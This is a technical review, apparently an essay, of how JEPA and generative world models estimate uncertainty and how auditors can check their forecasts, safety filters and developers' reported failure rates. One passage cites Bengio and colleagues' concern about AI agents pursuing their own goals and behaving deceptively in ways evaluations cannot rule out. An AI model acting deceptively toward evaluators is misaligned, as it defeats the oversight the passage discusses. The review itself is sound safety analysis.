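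If all the predictors give the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and the score is zero, because the uncertainty comes from chance. If each is confident about a different outcome, the score is high. The filter treats any predicted step with a score above the threshold as a failure, like a predicted collision. To set the threshold, the researchers use one score per run instead of one per step, because successive steps are not independent.

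The first test used a simulated car whose training data never included the dangerous area. With the conformal threshold, the filter correctly identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. With the threshold raised by 0.3, it identified only 43% of the unsafe states. Another alarm, which measured how common the predicted representation was without considering the action, identified 56%. The world model sometimes predicted that a car entering the dangerous area would suddenly reappear somewhere safe, and that predicted state looked normal.

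In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of attempts without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty and 20% with Seo and colleagues' filter. Successes rose from 58% to 72%, but the filter overrode about 38% of the actions. A version that didn't separate chance from lack of knowledge failed slightly less often (18%) but completed only 54% of attempts, because it ran out of time in many others. When the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a real Jenga tower, fewer toppled it with their filter than with the one that ignored uncertainty.

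Berger and colleagues found that disagreement can fade during a long rollout while the physical error grows, so a monitor that checked only the last predicted step could miss the problem. Seo and colleagues' filter rates a predicted future by its worst moment, so a later fall in disagreement doesn't cancel an earlier alarm. This works only if disagreement exceeds the threshold before the rollout drifts back to familiar states. Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that a forecast can be wrong in familiar conditions, where all the predictors may agree on the same mistake.

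## Models that predict a distribution over representations

Four designs from 2026 predict a probability distribution over representations instead of a single representation, so their forecasts include uncertainty. An alarm added to a finished world model has to estimate the model's uncertainty from outside. Three of the four designs use a training objective that involves only representations, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct observations.

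### What a predicted variance costs

For each number in the next representation, the simplest such predictor outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the encoder's value turns out to be z′, the loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

loss = (z′ − μ)² / 2σ² + log σ + constant

A larger σ shrinks the first term and raises the second. The table gives the loss, without the constant, for a small error and a large one.

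| Error | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.61 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 7.31 | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.51 |

An error of 2 gives a loss of 7.31 after a confident forecast and 1.19 after a suitably cautious one. Predicting σ = 4 everywhere doesn't help, because it raises the loss on small errors. Over many similar cases, the average loss is lowest when σ equals the typical (root-mean-square) error, so the predictor learns to estimate how wrong it will be. An ordinary JEPA uses squared error, which amounts to keeping σ fixed.

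The predicted σ also provides a scale for judging errors. If the encoder multiplies all its outputs by ten, the error and σ both grow tenfold and their ratio stays the same, so an error of four standard deviations is surprising whatever the units.

However, this loss can strengthen the pressure on an encoder to drop unpredictable detail. At the best σ, the average loss for one number is ½ + log σ. This is 0.5 for an unpredictable number with variance 1, such as one that records the random warning lamp. For a steadier number with a typical error of 0.1 it is −1.80, and with a typical error of 0.01 it is −4.11. Squared error barely differs between the last two (0.01 and 0.0001), but this loss keeps falling as features get steadier, unless the design sets a minimum for σ. An encoder can therefore lower the predicted uncertainty, and with it the loss, by dropping detail the predictor is unsure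 of.

### Sampling futures and adding goals

*VJEPA* describes a design of the same name, which is not Meta's V-JEPA. Its target encoder also outputs a distribution, and the predictor is scored on samples from it. A second term penalizes target distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian:

loss = −log p(z′ | z) + β · KL(target distribution ‖ standard Gaussian)

where z is the current representation and β sets the weight of the penalty.

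The paper proves that the best solution can't have a collapsed context encoder, but the proof assumes that the target encoder already gives different inputs different distributions. The loss alone doesn't ensure this. Its second term treats each frame separately, and the target's randomness limits how accurate any forecast can be, so the loss is lowest when every frame has the same target distribution. In practice, VJEPA limits the risk of collapse by computing the target's mean with a slowly updated copy of the context encoder.

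A predicted distribution can change a planner's choice if some actions have less certain outcomes than others. For example, one nudge is predicted to leave the ball an average of 2 centimetres from the goal, with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, and another an average of 3 centimetres away, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared distance is the squared mean distance plus the variance, which gives 4 + 9 = 13 for the first nudge and 9 + 1 = 10 for the second. A planner that minimises expected squared distance therefore picks the second nudge, while one that uses only the means picks the first. If the variance is the same for every action, both planners make the same choice.

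*VJEPA* describes estimating a plan's cost by averaging over many sampled futures, but its sampling-based planning algorithm draws only one future for each action sequence. It then picks the sequence with the lowest cost, which favours plans whose one sampled future happened to go well. If 300 plans each have an even chance of knocking the ball off the table, about 150 will look safe. Drawing ten futures per plan would usually reveal a risk that large, but would still miss a 5% risk 60% of the time.

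The Bayesian version, BJEPA, multiplies the forecast by a second distribution that represents a goal or constraint. When both are Gaussian, their precisions (one divided by the variance) add. Suppose the forecast for the ball's position has a mean of 10 centimetres and a variance of 4, and the goal has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The combined precision is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so the combined distribution has a variance of 0.8 and a mean of 2 centimetres.

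The result has a lower variance than either input and is much closer to the goal than the forecast. The forecast alone gives the ball about a one in a thousand chance of stopping short of 4 centimetres. The combined variance would be 0.8 even if the forecast and the goal agreed perfectly, so it does not show the conflict. An operator who wants to know what the model predicts has to look at the forecast before the goal is added. The paper keeps the two separate in training for a similar reason, since fitting the combined distribution to data would train the model as if the world obeyed the constraint.

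The paper's experiment uses an artificial linear system whose 20-number observations mix a four-dimensional signal with a much stronger distractor. VJEPA and BJEPA filtered out the distractor, while the representations of generative baselines collapsed. This supports LeCun's case for dropping detail, but it shows only what the encoder keeps, not whether the predicted variances are right. BJEPA also had a prior favouring constant states, which penalized it for following the distractor's drift. A developer who supplies such a prior has to know in advance which parts of the scene don't matter. The same prior could discourage the model from following a ball that rolls slowly towards the edge of the table.

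### Two outcomes instead of their average

A single Gaussian with a predicted variance can't represent a ball that goes either left (−1) or right (+1). The best fit has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so its peak is still at the post. The variance shows that the forecast is uncertain, but not that there are two possible outcomes.

Huang models the current and next representations together, using a joint density that splits into two parts:

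−log p(z, z′) = −log p(z′ | z) − log p(z)

The first term on the right scores the forecast. The second measures how unusual the current representation is, which could help flag unfamiliar input. If a single Gaussian describes the pair, the forecast has a formula. For two numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the predicted mean is 0.9z and the predicted variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. This variance is the same for every z, so a single Gaussian can't show that some situations are less certain than others.

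A mixture of several Gaussians can represent separate outcomes. For the ball, one component could sit on each side of the post with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the ball's final position on each side also has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average loss, including the constant, is about −0.19, compared with 1.42 for the best single Gaussian. Huang reports that mixtures recovered relationships with several branches in synthetic data and learned competitive features from CIFAR-10 photographs. In another experiment, Huang generated images of handwritten digits by sampling from the learned density. The density covers only representations, so turning the samples into images requires a decoder.

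Huang also points out that a joint loss can stop measuring agreement between the two representations. The loss includes a distance that is meant to pull matching representations together. If the covariance comes from the same batch of examples being scored, this distance always averages to the number of dimensions. Two representations of 192 numbers each have 384 dimensions together, so the average is 384 whether or not one predicts the other. One of Huang's remedies is to learn mixture components that all batches share.

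Giakoumoglou and colleagues represent several outcomes by giving the predictor an extra random input, as LeCun proposed in 2022. Their model, S-JEPA, learns from still photographs by predicting the representations of hidden regions from the visible ones and a latent variable u of 128 numbers. In the ball example, negative values of u could mean left and positive values right.

During training, one network chooses a distribution for u after seeing the representations of both the visible and the hidden regions. Another has to predict that distribution from the visible regions alone. The loss is

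squared error + β · KL(u chosen with the answer ‖ u predicted without it)

Without the second term, the first network could pass the answer to the predictor through u. After training, only the second network is used, and each draw of u gives a different prediction.

The weight β affects which outcomes the model keeps separate. If the ball is equally likely to go left or right, recording the side in u removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of at least 0.69β. If the ball drops off the table in 5% of runs, with a drop coded as 1 and no drop as 0, recording the drop removes an error of 0.0475 and adds a penalty of at least 0.20β. With β = 0.01, which Giakoumoglou and colleagues chose, recording both is worthwhile. With β = 1, the largest value they tried, a model with errors on this scale would keep left and right separate but predict an average of dropping and not dropping.

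S-JEPA's uncertainty estimates contain some information about its errors. Across all hidden patches, the variance between draws had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the prediction error. Within a single image, the average correlation was only 0.16, so the variance is a poor guide to which part of the prediction is wrong. A separately trained decoder turned several draws into pictures, which differed about four times as much in ambiguous regions as in areas such as sky or grass.

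The predicted spread was too narrow at first. Rescaling it by a single factor, fitted on separate images, cut the calibration error from 0.18 to 0.07. After rescaling, the negative log-likelihood was 0.63, compared with 0.98 for a baseline with the same variance everywhere, so the differences in predicted variance are informative. S-JEPA has only about 1% more parameters than I-JEPA. Its accuracy on ImageNet was slightly higher (73.5% against 72.9% with the smaller encoder), although each figure comes from one run.

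In S-JEPA, predicting a distribution didn't remove the need for the usual safeguards against collapse. The model's KL term limits what u can contain but doesn't restrict the encoder. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested this on 100 classes of images. With the safeguards, a simple classifier reached 63.9% accuracy on the representations. Accuracy fell to 41.7% when they removed one safeguard, the slowly updated copy of the encoder. When they also let training change the target directly, it fell to 1.2%, about the same as guessing.

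### Adding reconstruction back

*Var-JEPA* (Gögl and Yau, 2026) argues that the divide between JEPAs and generative models is largely rhetorical. Its model combines a JEPA-style predictor with decoders and a reconstruction loss. When all terms are weighted equally, the total loss is an upper bound on the data's negative log-likelihood. Var-JEPA is therefore a generative model, and its results can't show how well a JEPA without reconstruction would estimate uncertainty.

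In this design, reconstruction helped the representation retain information about the input. In a simulation, each input came from one of two equally common groups, and a linear probe tried to identify the group from the representation. With reconstruction, the probe was right more than 99% of the time. Without it, accuracy fell to 57%, and adding the Gaussian penalty that LeWorldModel uses raised it only to 83%. LeWorldModel, however, records object positions almost perfectly without reconstruction, so these results don't show that every JEPA needs it.

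The failed version scored well on a common check, which measures how closely the representations match a standard Gaussian. Its mismatch was 0.015, compared with about 0.11 for the versions that combined reconstruction with the Gaussian penalty. However, an encoder that output standard Gaussian noise regardless of its input would get a perfect score on this check.

Gögl and Yau then tested the uncertainty estimates on two datasets in which they controlled how ambiguous each example was. They blended examples from one class with those of another in a simulated tabular dataset, and blended each image in a set of handwritten digits with random static. They compared Var-JEPA's estimate with those of four alternatives, all classifiers trained on Var-JEPA's representations. These included dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how the output changes, and an ensemble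 of five networks. The table gives results for three of the five methods.

| Dataset and method | Rank correlation with true ambiguity | AUROC for the most ambiguous quarter | Risk-coverage score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: Var-JEPA | 0.640 | 0.805 | 0.209 |
| Simulated: dropout | 0.560 | 0.599 | 0.013 |
| Simulated: ensemble | 0.586 | 0.612 | 0.011 |
| Digits: Var-JEPA | 0.949 | 0.986 | 0.123 |
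| Digits: dropout | 0.379 | 0.763 | 0.025 |
| Digits: ensemble | 0.444 | 0.782 | 0.028 |

Var-JEPA's estimate followed the true ambiguity best, and on the digits it measured the amount of static almost perfectly. The risk-coverage score measures how often a classifier is wrong on the examples that remain after discarding the most uncertain ones, averaged over different amounts of discarding. Dropout and ensembles did much better on this score. Some of their advantage may come from making fewer mistakes overall, because the score depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as how well it ranks examples by uncertainty. Still, an operator who needs to know when a system will be wrong would care more about this score than about the amount of static.

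Var-JEPA's estimate comes from an encoder that has seen the complete input, so it isn't a forecast either. It is closer to a measure of how noisy that input is. The noisy examples in the test were also part of the data used to train the representations, so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar input.

On real census records, discarding the most uncertain half of the examples raised one classifier's accuracy from 85.2% to 92.1%. On records of credit-card defaults, its accuracy rose from 81.8% to 84.1%, but its macro F1 score, which weights both classes equally, fell from 0.797 to 0.780. This accuracy gain may have come from the more common class.

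### Ensembles, dropout and variance heads

The simplest way to add uncertainty estimates to an ordinary JEPA is a variance head, an extra output that predicts σ and is trained with the Gaussian loss. Giakoumoglou and colleagues consider this the strongest of the standard alternatives to S-JEPA. It captures aleatoric uncertainty but predicts only a variance, not the separate possible outcomes. Dropout, like ensemble disagreement, captures epistemic uncertainty. The researchers based this comparison on argument and did not run the alternatives.

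*VJEPA* presents sampling from one predicted distribution as a way to replace an ensemble without maintaining several models. But the two methods measure different kinds of uncertainty. A single model can learn that balls bounce either way off the post because its training data contain both outcomes. If the data contain no glass balls, the model has no basis for choosing σ for one, so it may output the small σ it learned for rubber balls.

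An ensemble of predictors with variance heads can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, much as Seo and colleagues' filter does:

total variance = average predicted variance + variance of the predicted means

At the post, five predictors might all give a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The total variance is then 1, and none of it comes from disagreement between their means. For the glass ball, they might give means of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, each with a variance of 0.1. The total variance is then 2.1, of which 2 comes from disagreement. This separation can still fail late in a rollout, as it did in Dreamer, where disagreement faded while the physical error grew.

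Gögl and Yau's comparison doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty, because for dropout and ensembles they measured the entropy of the networks' averaged class probabilities. This entropy is high when the networks' predictions differ, but also when each network spreads its probability across several classes.

### What the repair changes for each failure

Predicting a distribution avoids averaging different outcomes together if the distribution can have several peaks and the planner draws enough samples to include rare outcomes. It also helps detect wrong predictions, because dividing an error by σ shows whether the error is large relative to the predicted spread. S-JEPA's correlation of 0.33 suggests that these uncertainty estimates are still rough. A joint density or an ensemble can signal that an input is unfamiliar, but a predicted variance alone may not.

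If a model doesn't predict observations, predicting a distribution over representations makes discarded detail no easier to detect. When the encoder ignores the warning lamp, the predicted distribution can be narrow, correct every time and perfectly calibrated for everything in the representation, yet contain nothing about the lamp. *VJEPA* proves that a representation can contain enough information for optimal control without reconstruction. For VJEPA's own representation, this requires sufficiently flexible networks and nearly perfect training over many prediction distances, and *VJEPA* acknowledges that training alone doesn't guarantee it. Var-JEPA's reconstruction terms discourage the encoder from dropping the lamp, but only weakly if the lamp covers a few pixels.

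None of the four papers measured calibration on physical events. *VJEPA* used an artificial linear system, Gögl and Yau used tables and altered digits, and Huang used synthetic data and small images. Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured calibration, but for the representations of hidden patches in photographs.

A model can be well calibrated on each number in a representation and still misjudge the uncertainty in what those numbers jointly encode. Suppose the ball's position is (a + b)/√2, where a and b are two of the numbers, and the model correctly predicts that each has a variance of 1. If it treats their errors as independent, as simple Gaussian predictors do, it gives the position a variance of 1, but the true variance could be anywhere from 0, if the errors always cancel, to 2, if they are always equal. To check the predicted uncertainty in position, a developer would have to translate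 sampled representations into positions and compare those with where real balls went.

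## What an outside auditor can check and what developers report

Suppose an outside auditor has a world model's weights and 1,000 short clips of the table that the developer didn't use in training. The ball rolls off the edge in 20 of them. The auditor can run the model on the start of each clip and compare its forecast with what followed, but how to compare them depends on the kind of model.

### Scoring two models on the same clips

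Generative models that provide a likelihood are the easiest to compare, as long as they predict the same clips at the same resolution and brightness scale. The auditor subtracts one model's loss from the other's on each clip. Suppose model A's loss is 5 bits lower on average over 1,000 clips, and the differences have a standard deviation of 60 bits. The standard error is then 60/√1,000 ≈ 1.9 bits, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

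Model A could still be worse at forecasting the falls. If it is 6 bits better on the average ordinary clip and 44 bits worse on the average clip with a fall, its overall advantage is 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 44 = 5 bits per clip. To notice this, the auditor has to score the 20 falls separately, which requires knowing that falls matter.

Many video generators don't provide an exact likelihood. animajumdar names two standard alternatives: LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, and FID, which measures how different a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. Both compare features from a pretrained image network, so they can miss details those features don't capture. But the scores are comparable across models because the auditor uses the same network for all of them.

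JEPAs normally have no such common scale, because each encoder sets its own. But if two predictors share a frozen encoder, as two versions of DINO-WM would, the auditor can compare their representation errors directly.

If a JEPA predicts the effects of actions, an auditor can also measure its error in centimetres without training a probe. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) did this in *V-JEPA 2* with V-JEPA 2-AC, which adds a predictor for robot actions to Meta's video encoder. They recorded 200 small random movements of a robot arm from each of several camera positions. For each movement, they searched for the action whose predicted result best matched the representation of the next frame, then compared it with the action the arm had taken. The average error was about 1.6 centimetres, for movements of about 5 centimetres.

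Most of this error was a rotation. The robot's base is often outside the picture, so the image doesn't determine which way the arm's axes point, and the model's inferred axes turned as the camera moved. An auditor needs only video and a log of actions to run this check. It can reveal a systematic error in the model's predictions of the arm's movements, but it can't show whether the model has information about a warning lamp that the arm doesn't affect.

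### Asking about one hazard

To compare a JEPA with a generative model, the auditor can get a probability from each for a named event, such as the ball falling off the table. For a JEPA, the auditor has to train a probe on other labelled clips to turn the predicted representation into a probability. For a generative model, the auditor can generate 100 videos from the start of each clip and run a ball tracker on them. If the ball falls in 30 of the 100 videos, the model's probability is 30%.

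Sampling forecasts from a generative video model can be slow. In Assran and colleagues' robot tests, one such model, Cosmos, took four minutes to evaluate 800 one-step forecasts on one graphics card. At that rate, an audit that sampled 100 forecasts for each of 1,000 clips would take about eight hours. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 8,000 forecasts in 16 seconds, and its audit would need only 1,000 because it makes one forecast per action.

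The auditor can grade the probabilities with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a fall, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. The table gives the scores of four possible models on the 1,000 clips.

| Information about falls | Stated probabilities | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% on every clip | Yes | 0.0196 |
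| Partial | 50% on 40 clips, including all 20 falls, and 0% on the rest | Yes | 0.0100 |
| Complete | 100% on the 20 falls and 0% on the rest | Yes | 0 |
| None, and always predicts safety | 0% on every clip | No | 0.0200 |

The model with no information is perfectly calibrated, because the ball falls in exactly 2% of the clips where it predicts a 2% chance of a fall. The model with partial information is also perfectly calibrated, since half of its 50% forecasts come true. A developer could therefore truthfully report perfect calibration for a model that can't distinguish a dangerous clip from a safe one.

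The auditor can see the difference in the Brier score. If a fraction p of the clips contain the hazard, a model that always predicts p scores p(1 − p), which here is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The auditor can use this score as a baseline, and the model with partial information scores 49% lower. Without the baseline, a score of 0.0196 might look excellent only because the hazard is rare.

Twenty falls is a small sample, so an alarm that catches all of them could still miss up to 14% of falls in the long run, at 95% confidence. More ordinary clips would improve the estimate of the false alarm rate but not the miss rate.

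If a JEPA scores no better than the baseline, the auditor can repeat the test with a probe on the encoder's representation of the real later frame, and then with a detector trained on the camera frames. If the probe beats the baseline, the forecast probably lost the information. If only the detector beats it, the encoder probably dropped the information.

An auditor can use edited images to run a check without recordings of the hazard. animajumdar describes adding new objects or backgrounds to real frames before giving them to a video model. An auditor could similarly draw a crack on the ball in 100 frames and measure how much each edit changes a JEPA's representation. If the representation barely changes, the encoder may have discarded the crack.

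### Hazards nobody listed

The Brier score for falls does not measure how well the model predicts cracks, burning curtains or a child's hand on the table. The auditor needs a separate set of labels for each hazard, and some hazards may not appear in the clips. A hazard that occurs in one clip in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a set of 1,000 clips.

With a generative model, an auditor can also search for errors that nobody has listed in advance. animajumdar suggests generating several videos and having a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, reject the unrealistic ones. This could catch an object that appears from nowhere, but it would be less useful for detecting a realistic video of something that didn't happen.

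An auditor could try something similar with a JEPA by connecting its encoder to a language model. Assran and colleagues did this with V-JEPA 2, and the combined system scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. Such a system could serve as a broad probe if its training left the encoder unchanged. But a language model can guess that a ball is intact because most balls are, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the representation records the ball's condition.

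A person can also look at a JEPA's decoded forecasts for errors that nobody listed in advance. Assran and colleagues used a decoder that always turns the same representation into the same image, and trained it to minimize squared pixel error, so details that the representation doesn't determine tend to look blurred. In one decoded rollout, the robot moved correctly, but the cup was slightly too low by the last frame. The background was also blurry. They attribute this partly to the small decoder, so a blur doesn't prove that the encoder dropped something.

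### What safety proposals ask of a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone can't provide enough assurance for safety-critical AI. Its example is a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a failure, which suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. That inference holds only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers might become more aggressive around such cars. It is also statistically weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing the test.

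Their alternative has three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. If the model wrongly predicts that a push can't crack the ball, the verifier can produce a valid proof that a plan is safe even though the plan would crack the ball.

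Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to include every possible future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, the model should be cautious and allow for more outcomes than can really happen. It should also handle uncertainty, whether or not anyone can justify putting a probability on it.

A JEPA whose encoder discards information about cracks doesn't meet this requirement if the specification forbids cracking the ball. A developer could add a cautious rule, such as assuming that any hard push might crack the ball, but would have no reason to do so without knowing about the gap. Predicting every pixel doesn't guarantee that a generative video model meets the requirement, because the model can still give a dangerous outcome too low a probability.

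Dalrymple and colleagues also describe how combining independent safeguards can produce stronger bounds. If two safeguards each miss at most one hazard in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss at most one hazard in 10,000. A JEPA and a separate detector that uses the raw camera frames might come close to independence. Two probes on the same encoder would not, because both would miss any hazard the encoder leaves out.

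*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is mainly about a different danger, AI agents that pursue goals of their own. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't act. Its world model would generate theories, and a second component would use them to answer questions. Both would represent their uncertainty explicitly to avoid overconfident predictions. Bengio and his colleagues conclude that evaluations may find deceptive behaviour but can't certify that it is absent. Dalrymple and colleagues, who included Bengio, reached a similar conclusion about testing.

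A JEPA that outputs a single representation doesn't provide the uncertainty estimates that Scientist AI requires. Predicting a distribution over representations would provide them, but only for the information the encoder keeps.

LeCun's approach to safety relies on planning. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) lists the properties he wants in advanced AI, including the ability to plan actions that fulfil an objective, and controllability. His company, AMI Labs, similarly says that its systems will plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". One way to build a guardrail is to add a penalty to the planner's score:

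plan's cost = distance from the goal + penalty for predicted harm

An auditor can read the objective and check whether it penalizes a given harm. The operator can also change the penalty without retraining the world model. But the planner calculates the penalty from the world model's forecast, so the penalty can't reflect a crack that the encoder leaves out.

Assran and colleagues, who include LeCun, acknowledge that what the representation encodes inherently limits the capabilities of a world model like V-JEPA 2-AC. An explicit objective makes it easier to check what the planner is optimizing, but the auditor has to check the forecasts separately.

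### Failure rates for V-JEPA 2

The V-JEPA 2 paper reports how often real robots succeeded in two laboratories that were not in the training data. Assran and colleagues also tested Cosmos in one of the laboratories.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 0% |

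Each figure comes from ten trials, so a success rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%. The comparison also isn't a clean test of JEPAs against generative models. The planner considered ten times as many actions with V-JEPA 2-AC as with Cosmos, because Cosmos was so slow. Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so better tuning might improve its results.

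They also disclose that they tried camera positions by hand until one worked well, then kept the camera there for every task. The success rates therefore apply to a favourable camera position. Other limits in the paper include errors that accumulate over long rollouts and the need for a picture of the goal.

An operator can't tell from these figures which attempts will fail. V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't output a probability of success, so there is no calibration to report. For the kitchen videos, Assran and colleagues trained classifiers to rank the possible next actions. The main score is based on the classifiers' top five guesses and doesn't show whether their probabilities are accurate. The researchers do report that performance falls sharply when the classifiers predict further ahead, and they separate errors in the verb, the object and the whole action.

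Much of this is missing from the places where users are more likely to look. The model card for Meta's *V-JEPA 2* on Hugging Face recommends the encoder for video classification, video retrieval and use with language models. It provides sample code but lists no limitations, failure rates or calibration results. Robot success rates wouldn't apply directly, since the card is for the video encoder, but known gaps in what the encoder records would.

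Meta's announcement, *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025), reports success rates of 65% to 80% for picking up and placing new objects but omits the average of 25% for grasping a box. It does state that current video models perform at or close to chance on IntPhys 2, which Meta released at the same time.

Another Meta page, *Introducing V-JEPA 2*, suggests that world models could power wearable devices that warn people about approaching obstacles and hazards. A buyer of such a device would need to know what share of obstacles it misses and how often it gives a false warning, which success rates for a robot arm don't measure.

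### What the LeWorldModel results cover

Maes and colleagues report success rates for each task and, for Push-T, how much the rate varies between training runs. They draw each starting position and goal from the same recorded run, with the goal usually 25 steps later. This ensures that the goal is reachable, but also means the tests mostly cover familiar situations.

Their results also show why a planner's success rate is a poor measure of forecast quality. With the same LeWorldModel, success on Push-T was 96% with the usual random search and between 26% and 84% with three gradient-based searches. An auditor who knew only the success rates couldn't tell whether a failure came from the model or the search.

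Maes and colleagues also tested whether LeWorldModel's representation error rises when something unexpected happens. In three simulated tasks, they either moved objects suddenly to random positions or changed an object's colour. The sudden moves raised the error significantly in all three tasks. The colour changes had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant in any task. With PLDM, an earlier JEPA, both kinds of change raised the error significantly in two tasks.

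Maes and colleagues interpret the result as greater sensitivity to physical events than to visual ones, which is useful if colour doesn't matter. The lower sensitivity to visual events would be a blind spot if the colour change were a warning lamp turning red. Colour can also affect planning, as Lee and colleagues found with the red block. A non-significant result doesn't prove that LeWorldModel's encoder drops colour. Significance tests also don't measure the rate of missed events or false alarms.

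The paper reports no calibration, but it lists limitations, including short planning horizons, the need for recordings that cover the environment well, and weaker training when those recordings lack variety. An auditor can test for these limitations and check the probe results for rotation.

### Generative products and AMI Labs

Public descriptions of recent generative world models also list weaknesses but not how often they occur. According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates interactive 3D worlds, restricts what agents can do, runs for only a few minutes per session and can't yet simulate several agents reliably. Readable text appears only if the user includes it in the prompt. Google's *Project Genie* lists characters that are sometimes hard to control, delayed responses and a 60-second limit for the prototype that lets subscribers try the model. Users can notice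 all of these weaknesses on the screen, but the lists are less helpful to someone who wants to know how often a simulated push has the wrong result.

AMI Labs says on its website that it will develop applications "where reliability, controllability, and safety really matter", and names industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare. The site describes no testing methods and gives no failure rates or calibration results, though such numbers are essential in these fields. The company may not yet have a product to test. i-SCOOP reports that its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has said commercial applications may take years.

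Pascale Fung, a co-founder of AMI Labs, argued at the machine-learning conference ICML that a hallucination in text may be harmless, but a robot's hallucination can cause a collision. Her talk, published as Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* (2026), presents hallucination as a defect of generative models. She cites IntPhys 2, where she puts their best score at 55.6% and says JEPAs do better. V-JEPA 2 scored only slightly higher, at 57.5% on the main set. Experiments with DINO-WM showed that JEPAs can also forecast states that never occur.

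The research firm Sacra describes a partnership with the medical software company Nabla as AMI's clearest healthcare example. It says AMI's models would support clinical AI agents that need deterministic decision support. A deterministic model gives the same forecast for the same input, so an audit can be repeated, but the forecast can still be wrong. Sacra also expects AMI to offer both a downloadable version and a hosted service. A hospital could test the downloaded version on its own patient records without sending them to AMI. To train a probe, the hospital would also need access to the model's representations.
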